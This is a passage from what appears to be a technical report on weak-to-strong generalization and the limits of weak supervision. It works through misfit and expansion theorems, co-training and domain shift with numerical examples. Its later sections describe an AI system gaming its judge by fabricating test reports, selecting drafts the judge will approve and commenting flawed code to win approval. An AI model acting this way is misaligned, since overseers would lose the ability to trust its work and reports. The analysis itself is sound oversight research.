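Weak labels have helped least when the student lacked the relevant ability before training. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers. The paper also proves that, in its theoretical model, training on weak labels does not lead to the true answer.

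Weak supervision can still work in mathematics. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on labels from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching the labels. The student's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 18.9% to 26.0%, close to the 27.4% it reached with true labels. The supervisor solved only 4.3% of the competition problems, though its labels were for a different set of problems.

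*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences. It studied reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards, or rewards based on the model's own answers. Success depended largely on what the model had learned beforehand and on whether its written reasoning supported its answers. Models whose rewards quickly stopped rising had often memorised right answers and gave reasoning that did not lead to them. More reinforcement learning was unlikely to help these models, but training them on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning restored their ability to solve new problems.

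## The misfit theorem: students that cannot copy every error

In OpenAI's experiment, students that copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes tended to do better. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) formalizes this observation by proving that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least its misfit, the amount by which it still disagrees with the weak labels after training.

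The theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as a quality score for a program. A pretrained model converts each case into a list of features, and fine-tuning determines how to combine them into a score. The student's hypothesis class is the set of scoring functions that fine-tuning can reach. This class must be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. It is convex if fine-tuning adjusts only the model's last layer, because a weighted average of two weighted sums of features is another weighted sum of those features.

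Error and misfit are both average squared differences, error from the true score and misfit from the supervisor's score. If the class contains the true scoring function, and the student is the member of the class that best fits the supervisor's scores, then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student sees no true labels, and the supervisor's mistakes can be arbitrarily systematic. The correct information comes from the student's hypothesis class, which must contain the true function and exclude at least some of the supervisor's mistakes. Charikar and colleagues expect pretraining to provide such a class. They compare the student to someone who speaks several languages and is learning Italian. Much of Italian is a simple combination of what that person already knows, which isn't true for someone who speaks only English.

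### An example with two features

Suppose a program has two features, correctness and length. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated, so the average squared difference between two scoring functions is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. True quality depends only on correctness, so the true function has weights (1, 0). The supervisor overweights correctness and also rewards length, with weights (1.3, 0.4), so its error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

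If the student can use only correctness, the closest it can get to the supervisor is (1.3, 0). Its misfit is 0.4² = 0.16 and its error is 0.3² = 0.09, which is lower than the supervisor's error by exactly the misfit. The student dropped the supervisor's mistake about length but kept all of its mistake about correctness. More labels from the same supervisor would not remove the remaining 0.09, because they would all contain that mistake.

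Supervisors with the same error can therefore produce very different students:

| Supervisor's weights | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1.3, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

### The proof

We can treat scoring functions as points, with the average squared difference between two functions as their squared distance. Let g be the supervisor, f the truth and s the student. Training finds s, the projection of g onto the class, which is the point in the class nearest to g.

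The proof shows that the lines from s to g and from s to f meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from s towards f would lead to a point closer to g. That point would also be in the class, because the class is convex and contains both s and f. But s is the closest point in the class to g, so the angle cannot be smaller than 90 degrees.

In symbols, the point s + t(f − s) is in the class for every t between 0 and 1. Its squared distance from g is

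‖g − s‖² − 2t⟨g − s, f − s⟩ + t²‖f − s‖²,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the average product of a and b over all cases. This cannot be less than ‖g − s‖², however small t is, so ⟨g − s, f − s⟩ cannot be positive. It follows that

‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² − 2⟨g − s, f − s⟩ ≥ ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖².

The left-hand side is the supervisor's error, and the right-hand side is the misfit plus the student's error.

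The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's. If the student can use any weighted sum of its features, the angle is 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise the angle can be wider and the gain can exceed the misfit. Suppose the student's weight on correctness cannot exceed 1.2. The student then learns (1.2, 0), which has an error of 0.04. The supervisor's error is 0.25, so the gain is 0.21, larger than the misfit of 0.17.

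### When the assumptions fail

A student that can also use length will learn (1.3, 0.4), just like its supervisor. The misfit and the gain are then both zero. This is the regression version of imitation in agnostic learning. Fine-tuning only the last layer does not prevent this imitation if one of the model's features predicts what a human reviewer would say, because putting all the weight on that feature would fit the reviewer's labels perfectly.

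The theorem also assumes that the student chooses from a convex class. Yes-or-no rules do not form one, since the average of two different verdicts is neither yes nor no. Suppose a supervisor misjudges 20% of programs, and the student can choose only between the true rule and a rule that repeats all the supervisor's mistakes and adds errors on another 15% of programs. The true rule disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of programs and the second rule on only 15%, so the student picks the second. Its misfit is 15%, but its error is 35%, higher than the supervisor's 20%. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover classification. In their simulations with three non-convex classes of numerical functions, the gain still matched the misfit.

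The remaining assumption is that the class contains the truth. Suppose longer programs really are better or worse, so that the true weight on length is a instead of zero. A student that ignores length now has an error of at least a², even with true labels. Li and Cai call this minimum error A. For a student that can use any weighted sum of its features, they show that

gain = (supervisor's error in the part the student cannot represent) − A.

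In the example this is (0.4 − a)² − a².

| True weight on length | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The supervisor's labels, the student and the misfit of 0.16 are the same in every row. The student beats the supervisor only if the true weight on length is closer to zero than to the supervisor's 0.4. The misfit and A together don't determine whether it does, since A is 0.09 in both the top and bottom rows.

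Charikar and colleagues have a version of their theorem for a class that only approximates the true function and a student trained on a limited number of weak labels, which adds error terms to the bound. If the best function in the class has an error of ε, one term is of order √ε, so an ε of 0.01 adds something like 0.1, which is most of the gain in the example. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

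### Misfit in experiments

In Charikar and colleagues' simulations, a network with random weights supplied the true answers, and a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one on 100 tasks. The student's gain over its supervisor almost exactly equaled the misfit. The same pattern appeared when they used real data to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, and to score student essays.

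They then swapped the roles, so that the network with better features supervised the one with worse features. The misfit now matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same reversal happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 20,000 examples to 1,250, because the larger network then learned the worse features. A large misfit means that the student and supervisor disagree, but it doesn't show which is more accurate.

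Charikar and colleagues suggest using the theorem to choose among students trained by different supervisors, by picking the one with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit. On two of three molecular datasets, this method picked the best of eight students. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84. Some of the calculated bounds were negative, which is impossible for an average squared error, so the extra terms were not small in practice. A simpler objection for oversight is that measuring the supervisor's error requires true labels, and an overseer who has them could measure the students' errors directly.

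### Why unlabeled cases cannot reveal the gain

On a single case with true answer y, the supervisor's squared error minus the student's is (g − y)² − (s − y)². When we multiply this out, y² cancels. Averaging over all cases gives

gain = average of (g² − s²) − 2 × average of y(g − s).

We can calculate the first average from unlabeled cases. It equals the misfit when the student can use any weighted sum of its features. The second average depends on the true answers.

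Li and Cai's two worlds, described at the start of the report, show how much this missing number matters. In both, the supervisor reports 2u + z + v, a sum of coin flips, and the student learns everything except v, so the misfit is 1. In the world where the true value is u/2 + v, the average of y(g − s) is 1 and the gain is 1 − 2 = −1. In the other world, the average is −1 and the gain is 1 + 2 = 3.

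The unlabeled data are identical in both worlds, so a procedure without true labels reports "the student improved" with the same probability in each, however many more students it trains. A procedure that is right 90% of the time in one world is therefore right only 10% of the time in the other, and no procedure can be right more than half the time in both.

The same problem affects the choice of supervisors. Li and Cai add a second supervisor, who reports −2u + z − v. The best student comes from weighting the first supervisor by 5/8 and the second by 3/8 in one world, and the reverse in the other. Without true labels, no method can guarantee an expected error less than 1/4 above the best achievable, and weighting the supervisors equally does as well as any method can.

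Even if we know that the student's class contains the truth, so that the gain must equal the misfit, we may still not know the best weights. Knowing each supervisor's exact error may not be enough to find them either. In another of Li and Cai's examples, two supervisors each have an error of 5 in both of two possible worlds, and each is the best possible fit using its own single feature. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error of 4.83 in one world and 7.5 in the other.

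An overseer could avoid the problem by assuming a limit on A. Li and Cai's bounds guarantee that the student has improved if the misfit is more than four times A. In the program example, this requires the true weight on length to be between −0.2 and 0.2. But the overseer cannot confirm such a limit from unlabeled data, so the assumption needs some other basis.

### How many true labels are needed

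Only one average is missing, so a modest number of true labels can be enough to estimate it. The overseer multiplies each true label by the difference between the supervisor's and student's answers, then averages the results. In the two-world example, this product is always positive in one world and always negative in the other, so a single true label is enough to distinguish them.

An overseer will rarely know that only two worlds are possible. Suppose instead that true labels can be anything between −1.5 and 1.5, that supervisor and student differ by at most 1 on any case, and that the gain is at least 1 in one direction or the other. Under Li and Cai's general bound, 67 randomly chosen true labels are then enough to get the sign of the gain right with 95% probability. The number grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain as small as 0.1 in either direction would require about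 6,640. Adding supervisors requires relatively few extra labels. With 20 supervisors and gains of at least 1, 121 labels are enough to get all 20 signs right with the same probability.

Choosing the best weights for m supervisors takes more labels, but the number does not depend on how many features the student has. The expected excess error over the best mixture is at most

v² × (m − 1)/n,

where n is the number of true labels and v² is a limit on their average squared size for any kind of case. With five supervisors, v² = 1 and 400 labels, the excess is at most 0.01.

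With enough true labels, the overseer would do better to train the student on those labels alone. Li and Cai estimate how many labels this takes in a simplified Gaussian model. Suppose learning the task directly requires estimating about 50 independent quantities, while choosing the weights requires estimating 10. Suppose also that the noise in the true labels has a variance of 1 and that the best mixture of supervisors leaves the student 0.1 worse than ideal. Using the supervisors then stops being better at roughly (50 − 10)/0.1 = 400 true labels.

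These figures assume that the labeled cases are a random sample of the cases the student will work on, including those that people find hard to judge.

### The more accurate supervisor can be the worse teacher

The student copies only the mistakes it can represent, so a supervisor's error rate can be a poor guide to how well it teaches. To illustrate this, we return to the student that uses only correctness, where the truth is (1, 0), and compare three supervisors. The first two follow an example by Li and Cai.

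| Supervisor's weights | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 4) | 17 | 1 | 16 |

The most accurate supervisor leaves its student with an error of 1. The second has twice the error of the first, but its student is perfect because the supervisor's mistakes are all about length. We should not choose supervisors by gain either. The third has by far the largest gain, but only because it started out so inaccurate, and its student is no better than the first one's.

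Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their own errors can make the avoidable error any number of times larger than it would be with the best weights. In the worst cases, one supervisor's mistakes are large but almost entirely of a kind the student cannot learn. The student should rely on that supervisor, but this method gives it almost no weight.

How often this happens in practice is unknown, since all of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some directions. Accuracy seems to be a better guide for language models. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to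 recognise which of two chatbot answers people considered less harmful. Students of a given size became more accurate as their supervisors became more capable.

### Other losses, and calibration

Language models usually train on a loss related to KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Yao and colleagues extended the misfit theorem to a loss of this kind for numerical answers by adding an assumption about how confident the models are. As in the original theorem, the student's class must contain the true function.

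One bound for classification assumes nothing about the student's knowledge. The student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between student and supervisor. The student's error could be higher or lower, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

Yao and colleagues also studied calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. They measure calibration error on a scale from 0 to 2, and prove that the student's differs from the supervisor's by at most

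2√(1 − e⁻ᵈ),

where d is the disagreement between them. With d = 0.01 this is about 0.2, so a student that closely imitates a supervisor with a calibration error of 0.5 will have an error of at least 0.3. An overseer who decides which answers to check by looking at the student's confidence could therefore inherit the supervisor's overconfidence.

### What the student has to know in other models

In the misfit theorem, the student cannot represent some of the supervisor's mistakes, whereas in other theories it can represent them but is unlikely or slow to learn them.

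Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the student's answers towards zero. In an example by Li and Cai, the true weight is 1 and the penalty halves whatever weight the student learns. With true labels, the student learns 0.5 and has an error of 0.25, so it does worse than an accurate supervisor. A supervisor that exaggerates the weight to 2 has an error of 1, but its student learns exactly 1 and makes no errors, because the shrinkage happens to cancel the exaggeration.

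Early stopping relies on the order in which a student learns features. During training by gradient descent, the share of a feature's weight that the student has learned after t steps is 1 − (1 − ημ)ᵗ, where η is the step size and μ is how strongly the feature stands out in the student's internal representation. Suppose η is 0.1, and μ is 1 for correctness and 0.01 for length. After 30 steps, a student of the supervisor with weights (1.3, 0.4) has learned about (1.24, 0.01), and its error is 0.06. After 3,000 steps it has learned (1.3, 0.38), and its error has risen back to 0.23. This student can represent both of its supervisor's weights, but it still improves on the supervisor if training stops in time. That works only if the features it learns fastest are the ones that matter. If length were important, early stopping would discard useful information.

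According to Li and Cai, Medvedev and colleagues proved that early stopping can produce such gains in networks with random features, but they also found a limit. Under their assumptions, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error, so a supervisor with an error of 0.2 could not produce a student with an error below 0.03.

In some high-dimensional problems, a student can learn even from labels that are close to random. Wu and Sahai study this in a linear model where cases vary much more along a few directions than along the others. The student needs a representation in which the directions that determine the answer stand out. It can then average over many labels to find a weak signal that would be lost if every direction were equally prominent.

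In all of these linear models, the student's features are fixed before it is trained on weak labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose features change during training. Each case is a point in a d-dimensional space, and the score for a given task depends on a single direction. Pretraining gives the student a much smaller s-dimensional subspace that contains this direction, but not the direction itself. The student generates cases that lie almost entirely in the subspace, and the supervisor scores them.

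The number of cases needed to train the student grows roughly as s^(3/2) and hardly depends on d. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Training the supervisor on true labels can take on the order of 10 billion cases for one type of scoring function, even though the supervisor already represents the same subspace at the start. Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps its skills at other tasks if enough of its neurons are devoted to them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the target task can destroy skills that depend on similar directions.

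But the supervisor in this model is a small specialist that has already learned the task well, with error at most of order 1/√s. The theorem does not guarantee that the student will find the direction more accurately than the supervisor did. The result helps explain how a weak model's labels can quickly bring out a skill that a strong model almost has. Correcting a supervisor that is badly wrong about the task would require another source of information.

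## The expansion theorem: wrong labels surrounded by right ones

The misfit theorem covers numerical scores, but many oversight verdicts are yes or no. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves that a student can correct its supervisor's mistakes on such verdicts if the mislabeled cases are close enough to cases the supervisor labeled correctly. The theorem builds on earlier research into co-training, in which two learners see different parts of the same case and train each other.

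### Two views of one case

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) explain the idea with web pages. Each page has two views, the text on it and the text of the links that point to it. They assume that either view would be enough to classify the page, given enough labeled examples. A link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to a professor's home page, so we can use such links to label pages and then train a second learner on the pages' own text.

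Suppose 500 of 1,000 pages are professors' home pages. A crude rule based on link text labels 200 pages "yes", of which 140 belong to professors and 60 do not. The rule misses 72% of the professors' pages and wrongly accepts 12% of the others.

Blum and Mitchell's main assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a page belongs to a professor, its link text gives no more information about the words on it. To a learner that sees only page text, the 360 professors' pages that the rule missed therefore look just like the 140 it found. The rule's mistakes are random with respect to the page text, even though they may follow an obvious pattern in the links.

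We can make the two error rates equal by changing 37.5% of the rule's "no" labels to "yes" at random, so that 45% of the labels in each group are wrong. This is random label noise with η = 0.45, so a learner that tolerates such noise can find the true rule, given enough pages. Blum and Mitchell prove that this works whenever the two original error rates add up to less than 100%, which is true of any rule whose "yes" makes a page more likely to be a professor's.

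Unlike boosting, this method needs a slight edge on only one distribution and no more true labels. It depends mainly on conditional independence. If every page text can occur with every link text of the same class, only four pairs of rules never contradict each other: the true pair, its exact opposite, "always yes" and "always no". The unlabeled pages alone therefore almost determine the answer, which Blum and Mitchell took as a reason to doubt that real data satisfy this assumption.

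They thought the assumption was somewhat plausible because different people write a web page and the links to it. It is harder to believe when one AI system writes both a program and the explanation that a reviewer reads. If the system explains some kinds of flaw more convincingly than others, the reviewer's mistakes will also depend on the kind of flaw in the code.

Co-training can still help when the assumption is doubtful. Blum and Mitchell tested it on recognising course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. They started with 12 labeled pages and trained one classifier on each view. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labeled the few pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set.

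| Classifier | Error with 12 labeled pages | Error after co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Answering "no" every time would have given an error of 22%.

### From independence to expansion

Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, showed that a much weaker condition is enough. Consider only the positive cases, and the parts of them on which each learner is already confident. The distribution expands if, for some ε above zero and whatever those parts are,

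Pr(exactly one learner is confident) ≥ ε × min(Pr(both are), Pr(neither is)).

There are then always enough cases on which one learner can teach the other something.

Suppose the professors' pages form many clusters in each view, and a learner can extend a label from one page to its whole cluster. Under conditional independence, pages from one text cluster are spread over all the link clusters, so a single round of teaching reaches almost all the pages. Now suppose each cluster shares pages with only three clusters in the other view. One labeled cluster reaches three in the other view, and those lead back to as many as six new clusters in the first view. If the connections keep branching like this, the labels reach every cluster after many rounds.

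The proof assumes that neither learner is ever confident and wrong. In simulations, Balcan and colleagues let a small share of the connections lead to clusters of the wrong class. Correct labels spread quickly at first, but wrong labels then spread too, and accuracy rose and then fell. A few mistakes can therefore undo the gains if the two learners train each other for too long.

### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

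Lang and colleagues apply expansion to a student that learns from a supervisor's labels. They assume that every case has one true label and that the supervisor always labels a given case the same way, so the supervisor's mistakes are not random.

The neighbourhood of a case x, written N(x), is the set of cases that count as similar to it. If x is a sentence, N(x) might contain all its fluent paraphrases. The theorem works with any definition of similarity, provided that whenever x is similar to y, y is also similar to x.

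A student f is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbours the same answer, so that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

Expansion describes how far the neighbours of one set of cases extend into another. Take all the cases with the same true label, such as all flawed programs. Let B be the ones the supervisor labeled correctly and A the ones the supervisor got wrong. For any part U of B, let N(U) be all the neighbours of the cases in U. Expansion from B to A with parameters c and q means that

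Pr(N(U) | A) > c × Pr(U | B) whenever Pr(U | B) > q.

With c = 0.8, any half of the correctly labeled programs has neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabeled ones. The parameter q exempts very small sets. The condition needs to hold only for sets the student could produce, meaning sets on which some function in its hypothesis class is both correct and robust.

### Why the student corrects mistakes

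Suppose there are 1,000 flawed programs, of which a reviewer correctly rejects 900 and wrongly approves 100. A student trained on these labels rejects 95% of the 900, or 855 programs, and is robust everywhere, meaning that it gives neighbouring programs the same label. With c = 0.8, at least 0.8 × 95% = 76% of the 100 programs the reviewer got wrong have a neighbour among those 855, so the student rejects at least 76 of them too. It is therefore wrong about at most 45 + 24 = 69 programs, compared with the reviewer's 100.

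To copy the reviewer's mistake of approving a program, the student would also have to approve the program's neighbours, many of which the reviewer rejected. Each copied mistake therefore makes the student disagree with the reviewer on other programs.

The general bound uses three quantities for cases of one class: the share α that the supervisor labels wrongly, the share d of the supervisor's labels that the student disagrees with, and the share r of cases where the student is not robust. If d and r are not too large,

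student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + r × 2α/(1 − 2α).

Without expansion, we would know only that the student's error is at most d + α. When c exceeds 2/3, the middle term is negative and the bound can fall below α. In the example, the student disagrees with the reviewer on 45 + 76 = 121 programs, so the formula gives 0.121 − 0.02 = 10.1%, slightly above the reviewer's error rate. Lang and colleagues also prove a tighter but more complicated bound, which gives the 6.9% we counted.

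Neural networks are rarely perfectly robust, because a deliberate search can usually find a neighbour that changes the network's answer. Lang and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to students that give most cases the same label as most of their neighbours. If a student's answers to a case and a random neighbour differ 1% of the time on average, then at most 10% of cases can get a different answer from more than a tenth of their neighbours. The extension needs a stronger assumption about expansion, which must not depend on a few unusual connections between cases.

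### Cases the supervisor skipped

A supervisor may leave some cases unlabeled, and similar reasoning limits the student's error on these. Suppose the student is robust and gets a share u of the skipped cases wrong. Those cases have neighbours among the correctly labeled ones, where the student must be wrong too and so disagrees with the supervisor. The skipped cases it gets right have neighbours among the mislabeled ones, where it is right and again disagrees. If both kinds of expansion hold with the same c, then

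d ≥ c(1 − α)u + cα(1 − u).

Solving for u gives

u ≤ (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)),

or q, if that is larger. When the student is not robust on some of the skipped cases, a further term allows for them. With α = 0.1, c = 0.8 and d = 0.12, the student errs on at most 6.25% of the skipped cases, unless q is larger. If we assume only that the skipped cases have enough correctly labeled neighbours, the limit rises to 16.7%.

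With c = 1 and q = 0, the formula becomes (d − α)/(1 − 2α). This is the relation between error and disagreement under random label noise, solved for the error. Blum and Mitchell's setting fits the theorem exactly if we treat all cases with the same second view as neighbours.

An overseer could therefore label only the work people can judge and rely on the student for the rest, as long as that work has neighbours among the judged cases. Work far beyond human ability may have no such neighbours. In OpenAI's chess experiment, training on easy puzzles did not help with the hardest ones, even though the labels were correct.

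### The film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on film reviews, using a crude word-counting rule as the supervisor. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label, so it labels only 6% of reviews. The student was a linear classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into numerical features.

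| True class | Supervisor's error | Measured expansion (c) | Tighter bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly separated the class where the student improved on the rule from the class where it did not. The last column gives the worst of five training runs. Averaged over the five, the student was wrong on 31% of the positive reviews, which is slightly better than the rule, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

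On the other 94% of reviews, which the rule skipped, the student's error in the worst run was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, below the bounds of 37% and 33%. Across all reviews, the student averaged 81.8% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels.

A student that used only word counts did much worse. It copied the rule exactly wherever the rule gave a label, labeled every other review negative, and was right 50.1% of the time. Word counts show little similarity between a review that calls a film "an incredible burden" and one that calls it "a horrible burden", so they gave the student no basis for labeling the two alike. Both students had the same labels, and SentenceBERT's features supplied the missing information about which reviews were similar.

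The test was small, with two classes and one simple rule. It also relied on information that an overseer would lack. To measure expansion, Lang and colleagues had to know which labels were wrong. They generated neighbours by having language models paraphrase reviews, with or without the two key words, and used a classifier trained on true labels to discard paraphrases that seemed to change the verdict.

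Checking expansion over every possible set is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to find the set with the worst expansion. Lang and colleagues instead trained five students on random subsets of the data and used the smallest expansion they found, though the true minimum could be lower. They also left out the term for cases where the student is not robust, so the bounds in the table are estimates rather than strict guarantees.

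### Scattered slips and coherent blind spots

Suppose an AI system has given 1,000 false answers and a reviewer, who should reject them all, approves 200. The answers fall into 100 groups of ten, and the answers in each group make the same kind of claim in different words. The student must give all ten answers in a group the same verdict, and training favors the verdict the reviewer gave more often in that group.

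| Answers the reviewer wrongly approves | Student's disagreement with the reviewer | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in each of 100 groups | 20% | 0% |
| 4 in each of 50 groups | 20% | 0% |
| 8 in each of 25 groups | 5% | 25% |
| All 10 in each of 20 groups | 0% | 20% |

The top row describes scattered mistakes, perhaps by a reviewer who is sometimes tired. Every wrong approval has eight correctly rejected neighbours, c is 1, and the student corrects every mistake. The student also corrects every mistake in the second row, but the theorem no longer guarantees this because half of the groups contain no mistakes and so have no mislabeled neighbours.

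The bottom row describes a coherent blind spot. For example, the reviewer might never open the cited studies, and so approve every false answer that cites a real study, even though the study doesn't support it. These answers have no correctly labeled neighbours, so the student can copy the mistakes without penalty. In the third row, the reviewer occasionally catches such an answer, and the student does worse than the reviewer because it extends the reviewer's usual approval to the whole group.

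Whether a supervisor's mistakes are scattered or coherent depends on how the student groups answers. Suppose a reviewer's wrong approvals are spread thinly over medicine, law and programming, but all concern answers written in a confident tone. A student that groups answers by subject will correct these mistakes, while one that groups them by tone may learn to approve confident falsehoods. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe is an extreme case, because it groups answers by whether a person would believe them. The theorem does not determine how a student will group answers.

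### What puts right labels near wrong ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to cases that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use. Suppose reviewers recognise a crude bug but not a subtle security hole. If many programs contain both, the reviewers reject them for the bug, and the student can learn from those verdicts that the hole is a bad sign. The student may then reject programs that contain only the hole, even though the reviewers approve them. But a capable AI system may rarely write crude bugs, in which case the verdicts would contain little information about the hole.

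Even when both models can represent the truth, the mix of cases in their training data matters. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A supervisor that has seen few exceptions, such as cows in deserts, may rely on the background. The paper analyzes a regression model and compares the share of exceptions in the supervisor's own training data with their share in the data it labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student outperforms the supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student may not outperform the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink in proportion to the square of the difference. Human reviewers who learned on ordinary programs and then have to label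 many unusual ones could create the same problem.

Liu and colleagues partly remedied this by retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident after its first round of training. This improved results on several image datasets with 10 pairs of models, without anyone marking which images were exceptions. The method relies on the student being right more often where it is more confident, but a student that has fully learned a blind spot may be just as confident there as elsewhere.

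*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. The supervisor's structural blind spots limit how well the student can perform. To match the labels, the student gives up information it could otherwise have learned.

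## When the overseen model changes what is judged

A supervisor's blind spot does little harm if few cases fall into it. Most of the guarantees so far assume a fixed distribution of cases, and therefore a fixed share that falls into the blind spot. But when developers train an AI system to win approval, the system produces the work that its supervisor judges, and training can steer that work towards the blind spot. Even without further training, a system can shift its work the same way if it chooses which of its drafts to submit.

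### What an old error rate implies for new cases

Learning theorists study such shifts under the name of domain adaptation. As *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains, the usual error bounds do not hold when new cases come from a different distribution. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that does. For every rule h in the hypothesis class,

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + d + λ.

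The divergence d is the largest difference between how often two rules in the class disagree on old cases and how often the same two disagree on new ones. We can estimate it without labels. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error on old cases and error on new cases that any single rule achieves.

To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves λ. On new cases, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most d higher on new cases than on old cases. On old cases, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

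Suppose a reviewer approves programs with thorough comments and rejects the rest. Half of the old programs and half of the new ones have thorough comments. The reviewer is right about 95% of the old programs with thorough comments and 95% of those without. If the class contains only rules based on comments, d is zero. If comments are still as good a sign of quality as before, λ is 5% + 5% = 10%, and the bound on the reviewer's new error is 15%.

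But suppose the AI system has learned to write thorough comments mainly for flawed programs, so that 95% of commented programs are now flawed and 95% of the others are sound. Every rule's old and new errors then add up to 100%. The bound is 105%, so it guarantees nothing, and the reviewer's actual error is 95%. Applying the reviewer's rules to the unlabeled programs gives the same results in both situations, so we need true labels for some of the new programs to find out which situation we are in.

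*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) concludes that we cannot hope to adapt successfully when λ is large. Some later bounds don't use λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes one that replaces it with the error the true rule for one distribution makes on the other, but that error also depends on the true answers for new cases.

A richer hypothesis class can reduce λ, but it may increase d. If the class contains a rule that judges every old and new program correctly, λ is zero. But if the reviewer's rule disagrees with it on 5% of old programs and all new ones, d is at least 95%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes this as a trade-off between the error on old cases, the divergence and the ability to adapt. Boosting theory avoids the trade-off only by requiring an edge on every distribution.

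### A judge who is right 95% of the time

Suppose a judge approves 95% of good outputs and rejects 95% of bad ones, and only 100 of a model's 10,000 outputs are good. The judge approves 95 of the good outputs and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so 95 of the 590 approved outputs, or about 16%, are good.

If training increased the frequency of all approved outputs by the same factor, this share would stay at 16%, well above the original 1%. It falls if some bad outputs are approved more often than the model's ordinary attempts. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a fabricated test report that always fools the judge, while ordinary attempts are approved 5.9% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach by its approval rate, the ratio of fabricated reports to ordinary attempts grows about 17-fold per round.

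| Rounds of training | Outputs with a fabricated report | Approval rate | Good outputs among those approved | Judge's accuracy on new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 5.9% | 16% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 8.5% | 11% | 92% |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 1.7% | 64% |
| 4 | 89% | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.007% | 0.7% |

If we test the judge on a stored sample of the original outputs, it still scores 95% after every round. The approval rate also rises, so the model appears to be improving.

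A system that can predict the judge's verdicts doesn't need this training. Bad outputs that the judge would approve make up about 5% of the original distribution, so a system that writes 60 drafts has a 95% chance of producing at least one. In the theory of malicious noise, an opponent controls only a fixed share of the examples, but a system that chooses what to submit may control all of them.

### How far developers can optimise against a reward model

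Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of that model's comparisons between answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

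As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. For the best of n answers, the true score followed

d(α − βd),

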